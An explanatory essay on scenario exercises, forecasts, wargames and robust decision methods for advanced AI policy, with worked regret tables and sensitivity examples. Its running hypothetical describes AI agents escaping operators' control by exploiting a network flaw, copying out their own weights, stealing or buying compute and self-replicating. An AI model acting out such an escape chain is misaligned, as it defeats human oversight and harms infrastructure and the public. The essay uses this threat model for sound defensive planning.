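# The purposes and design of scenario exercises for advanced AI risk

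## What a scenario exercise is

A scenario exercise is a structured activity in which people build, analyse or play through descriptions of possible futures for a stated purpose. Armed forces, oil companies and climate scientists have run such exercises for decades. More recently, researchers have applied them to advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed humans at most intellectual work. Officials and people from industry often take part in these exercises. A government or company can use one to prepare for an event without first settling how likely it is, which matters when the event has no precedent and experts disagree about the odds.

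### One danger, four descriptions

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold, which its makers offer as possible but not necessarily likely. Definitions vary a good deal. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by Edward Parson and colleagues for the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, collects seven published definitions and identifies four traits that distinguish scenarios from other statements about the future. A scenario covers several features of the world at once. It includes little more detail than a knowledgeable reader needs to find it realistic. It usually belongs to a set, most often of three or four. Its makers claim less confidence in it than a forecaster would, but they still claim some, since they must think the situation likely enough to be worth days of work.

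*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, presents a scenario in which a massive cyberattack hits the United States and the government struggles to work out who is behind it. About a week later, investigators trace the attack to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals by taking their own actions on computers and networks. The agents have escaped their operators' control and are multiplying through the world's digital infrastructure, with no known motive. The scenario does not give a date or probability for these events.

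A forecast is a statement of how likely an event or value is, which anyone can later score against what happened. For example, a forecaster might give a 4 per cent chance (an invented number) that two or more governments will publicly blame a cyberattack on an AI agent that nobody controls before the end of 2028. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. This forecast would score 0.04² = 0.0016 if the event did not happen and 0.96², or about 0.92, if it did. RAND's scenario cannot be scored this way, because RAND never claimed that the attack would happen. A projection falls between a forecast and a scenario. It is a conditional statement, such as "if agents keep improving at the present rate and no new safeguards arrive, such attacks become feasible by a certain year".

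A threat model is an account of how a particular harm would come about. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, uses the term only for pathways to existential catastrophe, which includes human extinction and permanent disempowerment. Others also apply it to lesser harms. The threat model for the spreading agent is a chain of steps. The agent finds a flaw in the network that holds it, copies out its own weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), gets computing power elsewhere by theft or by paying for it, and starts new copies faster than defenders can remove them. A defender studies the chain to find the step that is easiest to block. The chain doesn't specify who is involved or the political background, so dozens of different scenarios could be built on it. It is also incomplete under Convergence Analysis's stricter definition, because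 a massive cyberattack would not by itself threaten humanity's future. Someone would have to add the steps that lead from the cyberattack to an existential catastrophe.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a scenario-based model of warfare in which the players' decisions shape events and events shape the players' decisions. It lists eight elements of a wargame, including rules, data and adjudication, and the scenario is part of one of them. The NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* widens the definition from warfare to any conflict or competition. In a wargame on the spreading agent, one team might play a government and another the agent itself. The government team orders three data centres to shut down, an umpire rules that a third of the copies survive, and the agent's team moves next. Two groups that start from the same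 scenario can reach quite different outcomes, so the NATO handbook warns against using wargames alone to predict what is likely to happen.

Many exercises that people call AI wargames are really tabletop exercises, facilitated sessions in which participants take roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. The *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a tabletop exercise as a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario in an informal, stress-free setting. Such an exercise doesn't need an opponent, and the next part of the scenario can follow regardless of what participants decided about the last one. RAND's session on the spreading agents was of this kind.

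Designers sometimes leave out a live opponent deliberately. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) considered two-sided games for a series of exercises on nuclear proliferation and rejected them. Each game might have developed differently, which would have made it hard to compare the strategies that different groups proposed, and running the games would have kept the researchers from watching the players. A common script made the groups' answers comparable, but it left out an adversary who could surprise the players.

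### The forms in use for AI

The first form of scenario exercise used for AI is a set of written futures. RAND has published eight for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. In "Cold War 2", development spreads across many actors and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States. In "The Corked Bottle", several actors halt development after a large-scale malfunction. Smaller sets often vary a single parameter, a feature of the future that differs between scenarios. Convergence Analysis cites the economist Antonin Korinek, who used three values for the arrival of AGI (business as usual, about twenty years, about five), and the AI company Anthropic, which sorts futures by how hard it is to make AI safe (easy, intermediate or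 very hard). Combining the two parameters gives nine scenarios and can change which value of each parameter someone prefers. For example, someone who generally prefers a slow arrival might prefer a fast one if safety proved easy.

Other writers develop a single detailed narrative, as the AI Futures Project did in *AI 2027*. A long chain of dated events gives critics specific steps to dispute, but leaves most other possible courses unexplored.

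A played session shows what people do when the news arrives, which neither kind of text contains. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that facilitators ran over four years, and RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AGI crises. The results depend heavily on who takes part, which NATO Allied Command Transformation counts among the limitations of all wargames.

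### Where the methods come from

Played exercises are the oldest form of scenario exercise. Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, developed the modern wargame in the 1820s, and other armies copied it. Before a British wargame in 1905, the Admiralty had expected to ship the army to France in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, which was played in real time, only 22 vessels were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, by which time Germany had won. After the game, Britain reworked its mobilisation and cross-Channel plans.

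In the 1950s Herman Kahn and colleagues at RAND applied the technique to nuclear confrontation, a subject on which armies had almost no experience. They took the word "scenario" from film and theatre, where it means a brief outline of plot and character. Their scenarios described a challenging but plausible crisis, and participants had to respond to it. The exercises sometimes revealed a fact that everybody had overlooked. In a 1960s exercise on a Soviet invasion of Iran, one participant realised that the local supply of usable jet fuel was ten times larger than planners had thought, because Iranian households cooked and heated with kerosene. Kahn later turned to society at large, and in *The Year 2000* (1967) he and Anthony Wiener used "scenario" only for a sequence of events, not for a description of the end state. According to Goeminne and Mutombo's *The Field of Scenarios*, most practitioners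 have since dropped that distinction.

Kahn's approach reached business through Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell had planned from forecasts, but Wack (1985) argues in *Scenarios* that forecasts work while tomorrow resembles today and fail when a firm needs them most. His team instead asked what each party to the oil trade would want to do. They sorted the exporting countries by the size of their reserves and their ability to spend oil income usefully, and found none with plenty of both. No government therefore had both the oil and the motive to keep raising output as fast as demand was growing. In September 1972 the planners showed top management a family of scenarios with a supply disruption in 1975, and the disruption came in the autumn of 1973.

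To weaken managers' attachment to steady growth, Wack's team also wrote scenarios in which the trouble never came, showing what managers would have to believe for that to happen. One scenario required three miracles, the first being large oil finds in every producing region. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of such a find at 30 per cent in each region. If the finds were independent, the chance of making them in just three regions would be 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent.

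This episode made the method's reputation, and accounts of it usually end with Shell's successful anticipation. Wack had reason to present the episode favourably, but he reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the following months. Harvard Business Review (2013) also cautions that Shell's scenario planning was never really about predicting the future.

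RAND's "Day After" exercises, run for the US Air Force in the early 1990s, resumed the crisis tradition. Millot and colleagues wrote four scenarios of nuclear danger, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia, and 239 people from the Washington policy world took part in at least one. Groups of six to twelve acted as advisers to the president. They began on the day of a critical change in the nuclear situation, then moved to the day after someone used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back to the day before, months or years earlier, to ask which policies would have made the course of events less likely. This last step is a form of backcasting, which means working backwards from a given future to what would lead to it or prevent it. The researchers chose their participants by hand and claimed no statistical weight for the results. Smith and colleagues drew on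 this method for their AGI exercises.

The remaining strand comes from climate science, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published a set of emissions scenarios in 2000. Each combines assumptions about society, the economy and technology with a path for greenhouse gas emissions. Climate models turn the emissions into changes in climate, and other researchers use those results to study harvests or sea level. A scenario here is a common input that lets many separate studies fit together. Climate scenarios also have far more users than any earlier kind. Shell's planners knew their readers, but *Useful global-change scenarios* (Parson, 2008) points out that the users of climate scenarios range from economists to the managers of a single watershed, and that they disagree even on whether there is a problem. The IPCC's scenario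 teams declined to say how probable each path was, and a long dispute followed.

### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Scholars have tried to classify scenarios because so many traditions use the word. The most useful classification is based on what the user wants to know. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) distinguish three questions about the future and two types of scenario under each. The right-hand column applies their types to the spreading agent, from the point of view of a government ministry.

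| Category and question | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive: what will happen? | Forecast (the most likely course) | How many escapes will companies report next year if present trends hold? |
| | What-if (a specified event occurs) | What follows if thieves publish a leading model's weights? |
| Exploratory: what can happen? | External (factors the user cannot control) | How might agents' hacking skills develop, whatever the ministry does? |
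| | Strategic (the user's own actions) | What might follow if the ministry makes cloud companies verify their customers? |
| Normative: how can we reach a target? | Preserving (adjust the present system) | How could existing regulators keep every agent traceable to an owner? |
| | Transforming (the present system blocks the target) | What would have to change if existing networks made tracing impossible? |

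Few real exercises fit only one category. Goeminne and Mutombo call most of them hybrids and cite the IPCC's scenarios as mixing all three categories. The predictive category is also contested. Kahn and Wiener would have refused to call a forecast a scenario, and Börjeson and colleagues include the category only because many practitioners use the word that way. For AI, the older, stricter usage seems better, because a reader who mistakes a possible future for a predicted one has misunderstood what its makers claimed.

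### Four purposes

Exercises on advanced AI can serve four purposes that call for different designs. In decision support, people compare their options across several futures. A ministry might ask whether identity checks at cloud companies help against the spreading agent in every version of the scenario, or only where the agent rents its servers. In sensitivity analysis, they change assumptions, such as whether the agent can copy its own weights, to see which ones affect the result. Value of information is how much a decision can be expected to improve if a given fact is known beforehand. The players in RAND's sessions favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so knowing the culprit would have been very useful to them. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for possible developments that nobody has yet identified, so a script that opens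 with a known danger suits it poorly.

Parson and colleagues observed that scenario exercises are seldom run with a clear understanding of their purpose. Shell's first attempt shows the problem. In 1971 Wack's team drew up four scenarios. One continued existing trends, one tripled the tax that producer governments took, one halved economic growth, and one gave coal and nuclear power a larger share. The scenarios were internally consistent, covered a wide range, and were good by most definitions, but top management could do nothing with them. The managers regularly staked millions on exploratory drilling, where they could reason from geological theory and comparable sites, but the scenarios gave them only four sets of numbers and no basis for judgement.

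The first set of scenarios failed as decision support, but by working through it the planners learned how the parts of the oil system depended on one another. They also found that some outcomes they had treated as possible were not. Wack writes that the later scenarios, which managers could use, would not have existed without the first set.

### What advanced AI adds

Advanced AI makes each of these purposes harder to serve, first because its capabilities have no precedent. Forecasters like to begin with a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases. Convergence Analysis notes that there are no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to calculate how often humanity comes through safely. Kahn's generation also lacked past cases, but it knew what a nuclear weapon was. Smith and colleagues point out that even the definition of AGI is disputed. Some define it as human-level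 performance on every intellectual task, others as the ability to pass rapidly beyond human level.

The second difficulty is that experts disagree on the probabilities, and discussion has not resolved the disagreement. Convergence Analysis reviews the evidence. In a large survey of AI researchers, answers differed widely and shifted with the wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with strong records at prediction, and gave them incentives to persuade one another. After months of debate, the specialists still put the risk of extinction from AI much higher than the superforecasters did. Forecasting platforms have a mixed record on AI. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus scored 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, where lower is better and answering 50 per cent every time would have scored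 0.25. A separate analysis found that the site did better on other AI questions, though still worse than on most subjects.

This condition is called deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. Parson describes scenarios as a tool for cases like this, where people are unsure not only about the size of known quantities but also about what causes what, who the other actors are and what they want. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some and fail in others, so planners still have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

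## Decision support: testing choices against several futures

Planners don't need to judge which scenarios are more likely unless the best option changes from one scenario to another, and even then a rough judgment is sometimes enough. To find out whether it changes, they can list their options, estimate how each would turn out in each scenario, and compare the results. A robust option does acceptably well in all or most of the scenarios, while other options do well in only a few.

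### Three options in four futures

Suppose the ministry worried about spreading agents must choose a general policy on advanced AI. It can take no action. It can adopt targeted safeguards, such as identity checks at cloud companies and security standards for model weights. Or it can impose strict early limits, such as a cap on the computing power any company may use to train a model.

Its analysts write four futures. In the first, AI progress reaches a plateau, and in the second it continues steadily. In the other two, AI systems quickly automate most work, and people stay in control of them in one and lose control in the other. For each option in each future, the analysts estimate the total cost to the country, counting public spending, lost growth and harm in a single unit. All the figures are invented.

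| Cost | Plateau | Steady progress | Fast automation under control | Fast automation with loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Targeted safeguards | 5 | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| Strict early limits | 30 | 25 | 30 | 20 |

No option is cheapest throughout. Doing nothing is best on a plateau, safeguards are best in the two middle futures, and strict limits are best if people lose control. Regret, the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same future, puts the four columns on a common footing. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, follow the statistician L. J. Savage and define the regret of strategy j in future f as

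Regret(j, f) = max over all strategies j′ of Performance(j′, f) − Performance(j, f)

Analysts calculate regret separately for each measure of success, because people who value different things will rank the same outcomes differently. When the outcomes are costs, they subtract the lowest cost in each column from every cost in that column.

| Regret | Plateau | Steady progress | Fast automation under control | Fast automation with loss of control | Worst regret |
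|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 5 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Targeted safeguards | 5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Strict early limits | 30 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

A ministry that wants the smallest worst regret chooses strict limits. Savage offered this minimax regret rule as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about the probabilities. A ministry that treats the four futures as equally likely and compares average costs chooses safeguards, which average 21.25, against 26.25 for strict limits and 32.5 for no action. A more cautious rule compares only the worst cost of each option, which again favours strict limits (30, against 60 for safeguards and 100 for no action). *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, judges this worst-cost rule to be often too conservative.

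The minimax regret result is fragile. If the analysts drop the loss-of-control column, the worst regrets become 5 for no action, 5 for safeguards and 30 for strict limits, so strict limits fall from first place to last. Lempert and his co-authors note that the rule can give too much weight to events of low probability and high consequence, and that it gives a view the same influence however few people hold it. In the ministry, a single analyst who insists on including the loss-of-control column therefore determines which option ranks first.

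The choice also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes that the ministry subsidise faster AI development, at costs of 10, −20, −30 and 100 in the four futures, where a negative cost is a net gain. The lowest cost under controlled fast automation falls from 15 to −30, so regret there rises to 60 for strict limits and 45 for safeguards. The subsidy has a worst regret of 80, so the rule would not select it. Adding it still moves the choice from strict limits to safeguards, whose worst regret of 45 is now the smallest.

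### How likely would loss of control have to be?

Instead of using either rule, the ministry can ask how likely loss of control must be for strict limits to have the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability of losing control, and assume the other three futures are equally likely. Across those three, strict limits cost 28.3 on average and safeguards 8.3, so the limits cost 20 more. If people lose control, the limits cost 40 less than safeguards. Strict limits therefore have the lower expected cost when 40p is greater than 20(1 − p), or when p is above one third.

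Officials who disagree about the probability of losing control can still agree on a policy if their estimates fall on the same side of this threshold. If one official puts the chance at 5 per cent and another at 20 per cent, both estimates are below one third, so both should prefer safeguards to strict limits.

The threshold changes only moderately if the other futures are not equally likely. If all the remaining probability goes to the plateau, where strict limits look worst, the threshold rises to 38 per cent. If it all goes to controlled fast automation, the threshold falls to 27 per cent. Any other split gives a figure in between, so the officials don't have to agree about the milder futures either.

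### No-regret and adaptive options

Strictly defined, a no-regret option has zero regret in every future. None of the ministry's three options qualifies, and large policies seldom will, because their expense is usually wasted in at least one future. The idea works better for small measures that a government can add to whichever policy it chooses, because it only has to compare including the measure with leaving it out. Suppose a confidential line for companies to report AI incidents costs 1 and saves 0, 2, 3 and 10 in the four futures. Its regret is 1 in the plateau future, where it saves nothing, and zero in the others. That makes it a low-regret option rather than a no-regret one, but few ministries would hesitate to adopt it.

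Recent proposals for American policy use this idea. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal strategies and ends with several no-regret steps as the foundation for a fuller strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims neither to win a race nor to slow it, and recommends measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and keep later options open. Such advice appeals to people who disagree about the future, but it can leave contested choices unresolved. The reporting line is worth having with or without a cap on computing power, so recommending it does not help the ministry decide whether to impose the cap.

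For expensive choices, an adaptive option may do better. The ministry could adopt safeguards now and draft strict limits that take effect only if a signpost occurs, meaning an observable event named in advance, such as an agent copying itself outside its developer's network. Suppose this plan costs 8, 8, 18 and 30 in the four futures. Its worst regret is 10 and its average cost is 16, so it beats all three original options under both rules.

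The adaptive plan then depends on a timely warning. If the signpost appears too late in the future where people lose control, the plan might cost 62, a regret of 42, which is slightly worse than safeguards alone. To keep the plan's expected regret in that future no higher than 30, the regret of strict limits if AI reaches a plateau, the warning must come in time with a probability of at least 37.5 per cent. The ministry therefore has to judge its own monitoring, which it can improve, rather than predict the future of AI.

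### Assumption-based planning

An organisation that already has a plan can start from it and look for futures that would break it. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a method for this, which RAND developed in a military setting. Planners list the plan's assumptions and identify those that are both load-bearing (the plan's success depends heavily on them) and vulnerable (events could plausibly overturn them). For each of these, they choose signposts that would show the assumption failing, shaping actions that make it more likely to hold, and hedging actions that prepare for its failure.

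Dewar illustrates the steps with a dinner on a restaurant patio. The weather forecast is a signpost, booking a table is a shaping action, and joining a motoring club in case the car breaks down is a hedging action. The ministry can apply the same steps to its safeguards. The identity checks depend on the assumption that a spreading agent rents its servers. That assumption is load-bearing, and it is vulnerable because the agent could steal computing power instead. Reports of agents running on hacked machines would be a signpost. Stricter security rules for data centres would be a shaping action, and an agreement with their operators on emergency shutdowns would be a hedging action.

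Planners use scenarios to find hedging actions. They imagine a future in which one of the plan's load-bearing assumptions has failed and ask what they could do today to prepare for it. Every scenario written this way bears on the plan, whereas some of the polished scenarios that organisations buy from consultants do not. Dewar reports that a typical application of the method reveals one or two load-bearing assumptions that nobody had stated. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturer's plans assumed that the economic boom would continue, and its head of planning was startled to hear this called an assumption. The market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. Dewar admits that the surprises the method has prevented are hard to count, so the evidence for it is mostly such stories.

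RAND's eight futures for a world with AGI draw partly on this method. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2025) combines two parameters: whether one actor or several develop AGI, and who gains power from it (the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development halts). The researchers drafted a story for each of the eight combinations, tested the drafts in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, revised them, and then wrote out the assumptions behind each story.

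In the future where a coalition of democracies leads, the United States keeps its lead in research and talent, and firms earn enough from AGI to go on investing. Allies help to keep advanced chips from rivals. Being first brings an advantage that a fast follower cannot match, and developers manage to make the technology reliable. Pavel and his co-authors say that the last two assumptions are unsettled. An official whose plan is to stay ahead of China can use these conditions as a list of points where the plan might fail.

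Pavel and colleagues took only inspiration from assumption-based planning, and their work stops well short of decision support. They chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, compared no options, and made no policy recommendations. Their futures could serve as the columns of the ministry's table, but readers would have to supply the options for the rows.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on American strategy that sets out eight worlds, comes closer to testing options. It contrasts people who put frontier innovation first, who assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy, with people who want to spread American AI systems abroad, who often assume the opposite. Each strategy would waste resources if its assumption proved wrong, so the essay urges Washington to look for choices that protect its position in several worlds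 and to adapt as events become clearer.

### Robust decision making

A real policy may depend on dozens of uncertain quantities, too many for a regret table with four futures and three options. Robust decision making, the method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out, keeps the table's logic but uses a computer to fill in thousands of columns. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes it as a combination of decision analysis, assumption-based planning, scenarios and exploratory modelling, which means running a model many times with different guesses to see what follows.

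Analysts begin by listing the actions open to the decision maker, the uncertain factors outside anyone's control, the measures of success, and the possible relationships among them. They put the relationships into a program that can generate any future in the range. They then propose a strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which that strategy has high regret. The analysts redesign the strategy and search again. In this method, a "scenario" is one future combined with one strategy, which is a single cell of the ministry's table.

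The 2003 study tried this on sustainable development over the twenty-first century, looking at how hard governments should push to cut pollution while their economies grow. One candidate strategy set a fixed near-term target for emissions in rich and poor countries. In the search, it failed badly in futures where cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, because enforcing the target wrecked those countries' economies. The researchers then proposed a strategy called Safety Valve, which had a similar target but relaxed it whenever the yearly cost passed 1 per cent of national income.

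Safety Valve did much better, but it still failed in 51 of 2,278 sampled futures. In the worst of these, pollution grew unchecked and epidemics spread through the poor countries. The researchers found that the strategy that did best on average in those 51 futures kept its targets whatever the cost. They calculated that this strategy would be preferable to Safety Valve only if each of the 51 futures were nearly ten times as likely as any of the others. The 51 would then have a combined probability of almost 19 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent if all the sampled futures were equally likely.

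That calculation serves the same purpose for 2,278 futures as the one-third threshold does for four. Conventional decision analysis begins by asking experts for probabilities on every uncertain quantity, but this calculation comes at the end, when only one comparison remains in dispute and decision makers can concentrate on it.

The researchers also asked a panel of RAND colleagues to suggest surprises that might make Safety Valve fail. The most damaging was a sudden technological advance, which lowered the required odds from nearly ten to about five. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this was all a demonstration. Their model divided the world into two regions and could not represent education, and the people who would have to live with the policy never tested it.

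### Applications to AI policy

Climate researchers now use these tools routinely. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 model structures from the published literature, derives candidate policies from them, and ranks the policies by their worst regret. It averages over unknown quantities within each model but keeps the models separate, since nobody can say how likely each one is to be right. It concludes that the robust choice is to cut emissions faster.

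AI policy work has borrowed the vocabulary of exploratory modeling more than the computation. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal, calls for a model that would generate tens of thousands of futures on which research groups could test their plans. Its author had not seen any such work on AI governance. A computer is useful here because there are so many combinations to consider. The proposal lists three ways China might move against Taiwan and four possible outcomes for the island's chip factories, which makes twelve cases before accounting for what the American or Dutch government has done to prepare.

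The proposal also warns that governments and companies may keep the relevant facts secret until it is too late to act. That would defeat an adaptive plan like the ministry's. It adds that if many groups built on the same model, they would share its mistakes, whereas today their mistakes are at least partly independent.

Climate economists can also draw on many published models that connect emissions to damage, but AI policy has no settled equivalent that connects a cap on computing power to the chance of losing control or the damage that would follow. A program that generated AI futures would mostly explore the modeller's guesses. Lempert and colleagues would answer that the program only has to produce plausible futures, not predict the real one. That is partly fair, because the program would still expose plans that fail under ordinary assumptions. But it would give much weaker grounds for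 trusting a plan that passed.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a less technical approach, a public registry of response plans. Leading AI companies publish safety policies setting out what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. According to Mengesha, these policies have no agreed response to cases that cross boundaries, such as a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself further. An independent panel would write scenarios for the registry, and companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

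This proposal uses the regret table in a new way, since each organisation supplies its own row without having to agree with the others about probabilities. Mengesha still expects resistance, because written triggers reduce managers' freedom to decide later.

Even at RAND, where robust decision making originated, work on AI has used other methods. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where twelve participants used backcasting, working backward from two attractive futures set in 2045 to look for near-term policies. They did not score any option across a range of futures.

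### Can scenarios guide a choice without probabilities?

The claim that they can rests on several premises, some stronger than others. One sound premise is that people can judge an option's results in a given future without judging how likely that future is. The ministry's analysts can estimate the losses from strict limits in a plateau future whether they think that future is likely or absurd. Their estimates may be poor, though. The figure of 60 for safeguards under loss of control is at least as hard to defend as any probability.

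If one option does best in every future, a planner can choose it by comparing the options, without estimating how likely each future is. The choices people find difficult seldom have such an option.

When no option is best in every future, the argument relies on the rule that planners should prefer one that does acceptably well across the set. That is a value judgement, and reasonable people may reject it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes mention entrepreneurs who would risk a great deal for a small chance of great wealth, and leaders who see the present order as intolerable. For such people, the few futures with huge gains matter most. The rule suits governments that care a good deal about avoiding losses, as most governments worried about advanced AI probably do.

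The weakest premise is that the set contains every future that matters, or nearly every one. Critics can object that choosing the set already weights the futures. Leaving a future out treats its probability as zero, and dropping one column moved strict limits from first place to last. The number of columns matters too. If the analysts split loss of control into three versions with the same costs and then weight all six columns equally, half the weight falls on losing control, and strict limits overtake safeguards. Minimax regret also implies a weight. A ministry that picks strict limits over safeguards acts as if the chance of losing control were at least 27 per cent, whether or not anyone there believes it.

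Published scenario sets can omit futures that matter to a decision. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and transformative, so none of their eight futures has AI stalling for technical reasons. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes such a stall in a scenario called "Plateau". A ministry that tested a cap on computing power only against Pavel and colleagues' set would miss the future in which it would regret the cap most.

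One reply is to include a wide range of futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes argue that leaving out a future that turns out to matter is a worse error than including an impossible one, because analysts can examine any future that changes the result and discard it if it proves implausible. This guards against omissions, but one extreme future can dominate a minimax rule, and discarding a future as implausible still requires a judgement of probability.

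The better reply is to concede that probabilities are needed, but to argue that people can agree more easily on whether a probability is above a threshold than on its exact value. The official who said 5 per cent and the one who said 20 did not have to resolve their disagreement. But the threshold depends on the estimated harm. In the ministry's table it equals 20 divided by the harm from relying on safeguards when people lose control. If that harm is 60, the threshold is one third, which is above both estimates. If it is 600, the threshold is about 3 per cent, and both officials should want strict limits. If it is 200, the threshold is 10 per cent, which is between their estimates, so they have to argue about the odds again.

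People who fear human extinction would put that loss far above 600, while people who expect a recoverable disaster would not, so part of the disagreement about probability becomes a disagreement about how bad the outcome would be. The 2003 study's figure of nearly ten to one has a similar weakness. It assumes that the futures within each group are equally likely, and the mix of futures depends on the ranges the researchers allowed for each uncertain quantity. An analyst who reports a threshold should therefore also report how much it changes when those assumptions change.

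## Sensitivity analysis: finding the assumptions that change the result

Recalculating the ministry's threshold with larger estimates of the harm was a small sensitivity analysis, a test of which assumptions change the result. A scenario writer instead describes a whole future, changing many features together so that they fit. A sensitivity analyst is looking for the inputs that matter, so the combinations don't need to make good stories. Some projections combine the two methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, projects how many AI models will pass given levels of training compute (the total computation used to train a model) under a "conservative" and an "aggressive" scenario. Around each path it draws an 80 per cent interval for uncertain inputs that do not differ between the scenarios, such as the price of hardware and the length of training runs.

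### One input at a time, then several together

The Centre for Future Generations gives each of its five scenarios a yearly growth factor for the largest training run and a slowdown factor that lowers this growth as electricity, chips and data run short. If the slowdown compounds each year, the largest training run in the Plateau scenario grows by a factor of 2.5 in the first year, 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75 in the second, and so on. Over five years, initial growth g and slowdown d then multiply compute by g⁵ × d¹⁰.

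| Scenario | Yearly growth | Slowdown factor | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 times |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 | 26 times |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 | 71 times |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 | 95 times |
| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 | 183 times |

The last column leaves out the Centre's adjustments for particular events, such as an invasion of Taiwan. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 66, but it is unclear from the table which of the two numbers causes the difference, because they mostly rise together.

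To separate them, an analyst can start from Plateau and change one input at a time. Raising only the slowdown factor to 0.9 gives 34 times, and raising only the growth to 3.5 gives 15 times, so the slowdown matters more. Varying one input at a time takes little work and is easy to explain, but it can badly understate what happens when several inputs change. Adding the two separate increases, about 31 and 12, to the Plateau figure of 2.8 gives 46, but making both changes gives 183 because their effects multiply. Analysts with many inputs therefore vary them together, usually by drawing thousands of random combinations (Monte Carlo simulation).

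The ranking also depends on the length of the period. Over three years, the change in growth multiplies the result by 2.7 and the change in slowdown multiplies it by 2.1. From the fourth year, the slowdown has the larger effect because it compounds.

The formula is also an assumption. An analyst could apply the slowdown only to the part of growth above 1, so that the Plateau's second year becomes 1 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 2.05 times. The five-year total is then 18 times for Plateau, 54 with only the slowdown changed, 64 with only the growth changed, and 256 with both. Growth now matters slightly more than slowdown, which an analyst would not discover by varying only the two numbers.

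The range of values tested can also mislead. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the yearly growth of the world's total AI compute at 3.4 times historically, about 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031. The largest training run may not grow at the same rate as total compute, but if it did, its growth would already be below 2.5 times a year, the lowest starting value the Centre used.

### Scenario discovery

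Scenario discovery varies a model's inputs together to find the conditions under which a policy fails. Analysts run the model thousands of times and collect the failures, such as the 51 futures in which RAND's Safety Valve strategy failed. A computer then searches for simple ranges of the inputs that contain most of these failures.

Suppose the ministry builds a testing centre that can handle models trained with up to 100 times the compute of today's largest, and asks under what assumptions it would be too small within five years. Its analysts draw 10,000 pairs of values for growth and slowdown, spread evenly over the ranges above, and apply the first formula to each pair. The centre is too small in about 540 of the 10,000 runs.

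The description "growth above 3.1 and slowdown factor above 0.85" captures nearly all of these failures, but only 54 per cent of the runs that fit it fail. A narrower one, "growth above 3.25 and slowdown factor above 0.87", misses a third of the failures, but 96 per cent of the runs that fit it fail. Practitioners use "coverage" for the share of failures that a description captures and "density" for the share of runs fitting the description that fail. Increasing one usually reduces the other.

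The chosen description becomes a scenario once someone explains how it could come about, for example through rapid expansion of chip factories and power supply. The 540 failures make up 5 per cent of the draws, but that share depends on the analysts' decision to spread the draws evenly, so it is not the probability of failure.

### The models behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published quantitative models alongside *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over its own development. A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a milestone, and a takeoff model estimates how fast it will improve afterwards. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that the story's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A median date is one that the event is equally likely to come before or after.

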